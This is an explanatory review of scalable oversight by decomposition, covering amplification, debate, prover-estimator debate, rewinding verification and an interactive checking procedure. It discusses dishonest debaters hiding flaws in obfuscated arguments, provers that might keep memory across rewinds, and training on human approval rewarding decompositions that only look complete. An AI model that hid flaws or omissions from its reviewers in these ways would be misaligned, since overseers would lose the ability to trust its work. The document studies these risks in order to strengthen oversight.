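*AdaLens* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) lets the user intervene in a data analysis while the agent is still working. It displays the run as a timeline and traces each column of data through the steps that use it. The user can add a line of analysis, or pause, change or stop one. In a case study, an analyst wanted to know what determined an unexplained popularity score in Twitter data. He stopped an analysis of categorical variables before it ran, then added one that modelled the score from three numerical variables. The resulting formula fitted the data well (R² = 0.95). However, a user who stops a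 line of analysis can also create a gap that the agent would have avoided.

AdaLens also summarises which columns the analysis has covered. This could help a verifier notice missing parts, because they could see when no step uses a relevant column. But the evaluation didn't measure that. It consisted of two case studies and a session in which 12 students gave the tool an average usability score of 87 out of 100. Liu and colleagues didn't give the students another interface for comparison or count how many errors they found.

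### A checking procedure for the rainfall program

Several of these ideas can be combined into a procedure in which the verifier starts with the original problem and turns to the AI's steps last. Nobody has tested the full procedure on verifiers. The four-subgoal rainfall program shows how it would work.

Verifiers should list the requirements from the original problem before looking at the AI's subgoals. For example, the requirements might be that a program reads numbers until 99999, ignores negative numbers, and prints the average of the rest. Verifiers should write this list themselves, because people who received a ready-made list with check marks became more confident in wrong answers.

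**2. The verifier lists the cases.** Each condition in the requirements suggests some. "Non-negative" suggests a positive number, zero and a negative number. "Until 99999" suggests a marker that comes first and a marker with more numbers after it. "Average" suggests a record with nothing to average.

**3. Mapping each case to a subgoal.** The AI's subgoals are to read until 99999, sum, count and divide. For each case, the verifier names the subgoal that would produce the required result.

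| Case | Input | Required result | Subgoal that handles it | What the program does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive numbers | 4, 8, 99999 | 6 | Sum, count and divide | Prints 6 |
| A zero | 4, 0, 8, 99999 | 4 | Sum, count and divide | Prints 4 |
| A number after the marker | 4, 8, 99999, 5 | 6 | Read until 99999 | Prints 6 |
| A negative number | 4, −1, 8, 99999 | 6 | None | Prints 3.67 |
| Marker first | 99999 | Not stated | None | Crashes |
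| Only negative numbers | −1, 99999 | Not stated | None | Prints −1 |

The verifier has to be strict here and not put the negative number under "sum", even though that step processes every number. "Sum" would add −1 to the total, and the problem requires the program to leave it out.

**4. The verifier can look for unmapped cases.** No subgoal covers the negative number, so the verifier can see that the plan lacks a filter before reading any code. The last column of the table confirms this. The other two unmapped cases show that the plan also lacks a step for a record with no valid readings. Because the problem doesn't specify what the program should do then, the verifier has to ask whoever set the task or choose something sensible, such as a message.

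The filter is easy to find this way because the word "non-negative" appears in the problem. The empty record is harder to find because the verifier has to think of it. In a larger program, the list of cases could also become very long, so the verifier may have to focus on the ones where a mistake would do the most damage.

**5. Check the steps.** This comes last because there is little point in checking the details of a plan that has to change, but it is still necessary. Suppose the AI fixes the missing filter like this:

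```
while number != 99999:
    if number < 0:
        continue              # ignore negatives
    total = total + number
    count = count + 1
    number = int(input())
```

The decomposition now has a subgoal for filtering out negative numbers, but `continue` jumps back to the top of the loop and skips the line that reads the next number. For the input 4, −1, 8, 99999, the program reaches −1 and tests it forever. The verifier can find this step error by following −1 through the loop once. The AI can fix it by removing `continue` and putting only the "sum" and "count" lines under the condition `if number >= 0`, so that the program reads the next number either way.

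## What this means for scalable oversight by decomposition

In scalable oversight, people's judgements often train the AI system as well as check its work, so a gap that reviewers tend to overlook can also affect the system's later work. Three well-known methods from 2018 rely on decomposition, but they differ in who divides the task and how much of the result a person sees.

### Amplification, recursive reward modelling and debate

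Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed iterated amplification. A person who can't answer a hard question alone gets help from copies of an AI model:

1. The person thinks of a subquestion that would help.
2. A copy of the model answers it.
3. After a few more subquestions, the person uses the answers to answer the original question.
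4. The model learns to give the person's final answer directly.

The model answers at random at first, so it is no help until it has learned some simple answers from the person. The person can then combine those to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns these answers too. To save human time, another model learns to imitate the person's choice of subquestions and final answers.

For example, someone comparing two designs for a city's transit system might ask a model how useful each one is, what it would cost and what could go wrong. The person chooses these questions and decides how to weigh the answers, but doesn't check each answer. The answers should be reliable because the model learned to answer such questions in earlier rounds, when a person combined the answers to simpler ones.

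Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five small algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as it did when trained directly on the correct answers. But a hand-written program supplied the decompositions, so the experiments don't show whether people can break down realistic tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling. People rate an agent's work, and a model learns to predict their ratings and rewards the agent accordingly. When the work is too complex for people to rate unaided, agents trained on simpler tasks help them evaluate it. If an agent writes a fantasy novel, for example, other agents might summarise the plot, check the grammar and assess the prose for the user, who then combines their reports into a rating.

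Leike and colleagues warn that this breakdown has to be exhaustive, because the new agent could do anything with an aspect that nobody assesses. If no assistant checks for plagiarism, for example, a novel copied from an obscure book could get an excellent rating. They suggest having one agent propose the breakdown and another look for omissions.

In debate, two competing agents decide how to break down the problem. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) gives an example in which Alice recommends a holiday in Alaska and Bob recommends Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited one takes only two weeks. The judge has to settle only this last point and never sees most of the arguments for either place. If Alice leaves out something important, Bob can win by raising it.

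| Method | Who chooses the split | Who judges the parts | Who judges the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | A person, or a model that imitates them | Copies of the model answer them, with no separate check | The person |
| Recursive reward modelling | The user, perhaps with help from agents | Assistant agents | The user |
| Debate | The debaters | The human judge, but only where the debate ends | Nobody, unless a debater challenges it |

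Debate has an advantage when people can't think of the right subquestions, because the debaters can find them. But debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues say should be tested in each setting. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It was right 59.4% of the time with random pixels and 88.9% when an honest and a dishonest debater chose them. This result is encouraging, but the debaters could not lie about a pixel, and no people took part.

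### How small errors add up

Suppose a conclusion depends on 20 parts and a person judges each one correctly with probability 0.98. If the mistakes are independent, the chance of judging all 20 correctly is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67.

With three independent judges and a majority vote, the chance of a correct verdict on one part rises to

0.98³ + 3 × 0.98² × 0.02 ≈ 0.9988,

and the chance of 20 correct verdicts rises to 0.9988²⁰ ≈ 0.98. This takes 60 judgements instead of 20, which may be a reasonable price.

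The benefit depends heavily on the judges making independent mistakes. Suppose each judge is still wrong 2% of the time, but half of those mistakes are shared by all the judges. The majority is then right about all 20 parts with probability 0.81, and adding judges cannot raise this above 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

People are likely to make the same mistake when a false claim fits what they already believe. Irving and colleagues worry about this belief bias, which resembles the confirmation bias that may have misled people who researched AI answers. They suggest, among other remedies, taking a majority vote of randomly chosen judges, but that helps only if the judges have different beliefs.

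AI judges have a similar problem. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a model repeatedly judged solutions to maths problems, and a solution failed if it got enough negative votes. Extra votes caught more wrong solutions at first, but the improvement levelled off. All the votes came from the same model, so they couldn't correct mistakes it made consistently.

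Voting also can't add a missing part. If 10% of decompositions lack an essential part, the chance that a decomposition is complete and every verdict on its parts is correct falls from 0.98 to 0.88.

How much harm mistaken verdicts do depends on how the verdicts are combined. If a single mistake can ruin the result, the relevant figure is the 0.67 chance that all 20 independent judgements are correct. If the conclusion holds despite any five mistakes, the relevant figure is the chance of six or more, which is only about two in a million. For this reason, several theoretical proposals require conclusions that can tolerate some wrong answers.

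### When people are consistently wrong

Theorists can model oversight as a computation M that uses answers from a fallible human H. M divides the problem, sends questions to H and combines the answers. M is too long to run in full, so a protocol such as debate checks selected parts of it. H's answers are probabilistic, because a person may answer the same question differently on different days. Oversight works if M(H), the result of running M with this human, is safe.

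If H makes only random mistakes, M can ask again and compare the answers. But if H is consistently wrong about some kind of question, asking again will usually produce the same mistake, so M has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

Nobody knows in advance which questions H will get wrong, but it might be reasonable to assume that H is wrong about at most a fraction ε of them. A debate can build in this assumption by letting Bob, who is attacking Alice's claim, overrule some of the human answers. Bob commits to a rule for which answers to overrule, covering at most a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives Bob's overruling. An argument that rests on one crucial human judgement will usually fail, because Bob can overrule that judgement. An argument that draws on several unrelated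 kinds of judgement has a better chance.

It is hard to say which questions ε should cover. People might be right about 99% of the questions they normally meet, while debaters steer them towards strange ones that fall mostly in the other 1%. Defining ε over the questions that come up in debates avoids this problem, but then somebody has to estimate how reliable people are on strange questions, often with no correct answers to compare against.

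Bob may also have too much power. The questions relevant to one narrow topic may make up far less than ε of all questions, so if Bob sees the topic before choosing his rule, he could overrule every relevant answer and defeat a true claim.

The model also takes M as given. If none of M's questions cover negative rainfall readings, correcting H's answers won't help, because H never made a mistake about them.

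### Flaws that nobody can find

A decomposition can mislead a verifier even when nothing is missing. Suppose Alice falsely claims that 8,633 is prime and splits the claim into three parts:

1. It has no factor from 2 to 30.
2. It has no factor from 31 to 60.
3. It has no factor from 61 to 92.

The structure is sound. If all three parts were true, 8,633 would be prime, because any composite number has a factor no larger than its square root, which here is about 92.9. But part 3 is false, since 8,633 = 89 × 97, and Bob can find these factors with a calculator.

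Now suppose the number is hundreds of digits long and is the product of two large primes. The fast Miller–Rabin test can prove that it is composite without finding its factors, and nobody knows a practical way for ordinary computers to find them. Both debaters know that one of Alice's parts is false, but neither can tell which. If Bob has to name the false part, he will probably choose a true one, which Alice can then split into smaller ranges for the next round. With ten parts at each of three levels, Bob would find the flaw by guessing in about one in 1,000 debates.

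This is the obfuscated arguments problem. The flaw in this example is a step error, but the split replaces an easy question with several hard ones, which makes the error almost impossible to find. The problem arose unplanned in debate experiments that Beth Barnes described in 2020.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduces protocols in which an honest debater can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest one uses vastly more. However, the debaters have to write out a complete argument that people could judge. For a large software change, that would mean documenting why every piece of the code works. This gives up much of the convenience of splitting the problem and examining only one part.

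### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, no longer require Bob to locate the flaw. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims.
2. Bob, the estimator, says how likely the subclaims are to be true, separately and in combination.
3. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
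4. They repeat the process with that subclaim until they reach something a person can judge.

Alice gains points when Bob's probabilities are wrong in the direction she predicted, and loses points when they are wrong in the other direction.

Suppose Alice splits the claim about the huge number into ten ranges. Bob can say that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and give each a 90% chance of being true, so he is confident that the whole claim is false even though each part is probably true. To gain much, Alice has to find a subclaim for which 90% is badly wrong, but she doesn't know where the factor is either. She will usually pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. If she hides the flaw again at the next level, he will be off by about one point.

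Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any strategy Alice uses, Bob has a strategy that limits her average reward without using much more computation than hers. In July 2026 they corrected an error in the original proof. Constructing Bob's strategy the way the proof does requires knowing the correct answers, so training would have to find it some other way.

An honest Alice also has to avoid delicate arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε. For example, suppose 8 of 12 studies find that a drug works, and the claim is that most of the 12 do. The majority disappears only if at least two of the eight are wrong. On average, at most 8ε of them are wrong, so the chance that two or more are wrong is at most 4ε, and ρ is 4. If the claim instead requires all 12 subclaims to be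 true, a single error can change the conclusion, and ρ is 12.

The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρᵈ, where d is the number of levels. With three levels, that is 64 debates for the majority claim and 1,728 for the claim that needs every part. The proof's limit on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, and this is about 69 billion for 12 subclaims. The theory is therefore practical only when each split has few parts, but stable arguments tend to have many overlapping pieces of evidence.

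To avoid accepting false claims, the protocol also rejects true claims when Alice can find only unstable arguments for them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could use machine-checked proofs for mathematical subclaims, where every step matters, and this protocol for claims that rest on much imperfect evidence.

The protocol also starts with an agreed rule for what follows from the subclaims. If that rule allows "read, sum, count and divide" to establish that a rainfall program is correct, we can't expect the debate to expose the missing filter. The last round relies on human judgement, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

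### When the verifier already has the computation

Debate needs two agents of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) removes this requirement for some computations. A single untrusted AI system, the prover, has to convince a verifier that a computation gives a particular result. The verifier has a short description of the computation and can put a few of its questions to a human expert.

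For the method aimed at human judgement, the computation has to be robust, which means that its result stays the same if at most a fraction ε of the expert's answers change. In simplified form, the prover shows that the result follows from a record of the expert's answers, and the verifier checks a random sample of that record with the expert. A false result requires more than a fraction ε of the recorded answers to be wrong. If ε is 5%, a sample of 60 will include at least one wrong answer with probability

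1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.95,

whether the record contains a thousand answers or a billion.

The proof shows only that the prover carried out the computation in the description, so it matters a great deal that the verifier already has that description. If the description is "read until 99999, sum, count, divide", the prover can give a valid proof that the input 4, −1, 8, 99999 produces 3.67, even though the user wanted 6. The method protects against step errors, but someone must already have removed any structural errors from the description.

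Most research has no description like this. An AI system could write one, but people would then face the same problem they began with, because they would have to check whether it describes the right procedure.

The need for robustness also restricts which tasks can be checked. Chen and colleagues cite a proof that no such method can efficiently check every computation that consults an outside source. If one wrong answer from that source can change the result, the verifier may have to check every answer. Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks more robust by rewording questions or taking the majority answer from several people, although neither will fix a mistake everyone makes.

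Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, make this kind of checking cheaper by using the fact that people can save an AI model's state and restore it later. The verifier asks the prover about one part of its record, restores the saved state, and asks about another part. The prover can't adjust its later answers to fit the earlier questions because it doesn't remember them. This is a bit like interviewing witnesses separately. The method assumes that:

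- the prover has no memory that survives the rewind, such as a file on another computer
- the verifier has read the full description of a fixed computation once and can reuse that preparation
- the result doesn't change if a fraction ε of the outside answers are wrong

In a test with an image classifier in place of the human expert, the verifier asked a median of about 76 questions, while the largest computation involved 67 million. After the preparation, checking a computation was faster than running it only when the computation involved more than about seven million questions. The assumption about memory may be hard to guarantee for an AI agent that can write files or send messages.

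### Deciding the structure with the user

If the description is so important, decomposition may be most useful before the AI system starts work. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) built a system that helps non-experts specify a website. It turns a vague request into a tree of small decisions and works through the branches one at a time. The user chooses or ranks options, or answers "don't care" or "don't know". After each branch, the system summarises the user's preferences and revises the rest of the tree. It then writes a requirements document.

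This puts people's effort where they have an advantage. A user may be unable to judge finished code but still know who should be allowed to edit a recipe. Changing a decision also takes less work before the AI system has built anything.

Zhou and colleagues tested the system on 37 websites. The table shows the share of each site's intended requirements that appeared in the document.

| Model that wrote the document | Coding tool, no questions | Ordinary chat | Tree of decisions |
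|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.481 | 0.503 | 0.670 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.597 | 0.565 | 0.618 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.464 | 0.359 | 0.554 |

The tree did best with all three models. The headline 54% improvement comes from comparing it with ordinary chat on Gemini. Compared with the coding tools, it improved the score by 39% for GPT-5, 19% for Gemini and 4% for Claude. The 54% may be too high, because the simple averages of the scores for the documents' five sections are 0.403 with chat and 0.528 with the tree, a 31% improvement.

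The experiment also made the structure easier to get right than usual. Every target document had the same five sections, including core functions and business rules, and the tree started with those five as its main branches. Another AI model simulated the users and had the complete target document to answer from. Real users often haven't thought about a requirement until somebody asks, and may then give a poor answer.

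One real non-expert also used the system, on ten cases with requirements supplied in advance. Scores rose as that person answered more questions, but the test included no other method for comparison. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the system could amplify an early misunderstanding, since each answer shapes later questions. The results suggest that choosing the structure with the user is promising, but they don't show how often people notice a missing branch.

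When the work is already finished, the checker can choose how to divide it instead. The system from Nie and colleagues repeatedly divides a solution into smaller pieces and looks for errors in each piece and in the solution as a whole. A separate step then decides whether each suspected error is real and serious. At the same low rate of rejecting correct solutions, the system left people an average of 46% fewer wrong solutions to review than voting did. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints the researchers gave it.

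That is good evidence for this kind of checking as a whole, but it doesn't isolate the effect of letting the checker choose the split. A checker who looks at the whole solution can also notice gaps that wouldn't appear in any one piece.

### Fuzzy parts and shared assumptions

Some work doesn't divide into parts that people can judge reliably. Bowkis and colleagues call a task fuzzy if it lacks clear criteria for success, and they are most concerned about fuzzy tasks on which human judgement is consistently flawed. Suppose researchers want to know whether a new AI system is secretly pursuing its own goals. One part of the question might be how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned small model reveals about the new system. Experts could easily disagree about that even if they agreed on every detail of the experiment.

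Bowkis and colleagues still think decomposition can help if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. They regard it as an open question how often this is true in alignment research. The 2018 methods largely assume that one person can give a clear and correct verdict on each part, so they offer little guidance on what to do when experts disagree.

Combining the judgments can be harder still, as with the ten safety papers that all rest on one doubtful assumption. If each paper has a 10% chance of being misleading, a reader who treats them as independent will calculate a one in ten billion chance that all ten are misleading, when the chance could be as high as 10%. Judging each paper more carefully won't reveal this error unless somebody asks what the papers have in common.

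A reviewer could ask an AI system to pick out the few most important papers, which would leave fewer connections to consider. But the reviewer would then have to trust that the system didn't leave out the paper that matters most.

Prover-estimator debate partly addresses this by letting Bob say that certain subclaims are likely to be true or false together. To do so, he needs a probability for every combination of answers, which is why his work grows quickly with the number of subclaims. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that existing protocols lack a satisfactory way to combine correlated evidence.

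### Could approval of the parts reward missing parts?

If people reward an AI system when they approve all the parts of its work, training could favour decompositions that only look complete. This is an inference from how these methods work, and none of these studies tested it directly.

Suppose a task has five easy parts and one hard one. Reviewers approve each easy part with probability 0.98 and the hard one with probability 0.70. A system that includes all six gets full approval with probability 0.98⁵ × 0.70 ≈ 0.63. If it leaves out the hard part and nobody notices, the probability rises to 0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90. Leaving out the hard part improves the system's chance of full approval as long as reviewers notice the omission less than 30% of the time.

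More generally, if reviewers approve the hard part with probability a and notice its absence with probability c, training favours leaving it out whenever

c < 1 − a.

Training reinforces whatever earns the reward, so the system can mislead people without intending to. The hard part might be the kind of special case that people often forget when writing rainfall programs.

Bowkis and colleagues expect training on human approval to concentrate an AI system's errors among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If missing parts of a decomposition are harder to notice than faulty ones, missing parts should make up a growing share of the errors that remain.

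A reward in the website study has a similar flaw. In one version of the training, the system lost reward when the simulated user answered "don't care", but not when it failed to ask an essential question. The average score rose slightly, from 0.527 to 0.536. Scores rose on both sections used in training but fell on two of the other three, from 0.539 to 0.522 and from 0.524 to 0.496. These changes are small enough to be chance, so they are weak evidence at most. Adding a reward based on the target document raised the average to 0.559 and improved all five sections.

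That result suggests that one way to avoid the problem is to reward the finished work for meeting the original requirements, as well as rewarding its parts. Debate and recursive reward modelling offer another way, because an opponent or critic can earn a reward for pointing out an omission. Both approaches need somebody to recognise what is missing, and Ought's judges often overlooked gaps even when their only task was to decide whether the parts supported the whole.

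Researchers could test the inference by training two copies of a model on the same programming tasks. They would reward one copy for people's approval of each part, and the other for passing hidden tests that include the special cases. If the inference is right, the copy trained on approval should increasingly leave out required parts, while its reviewers remain just as satisfied.
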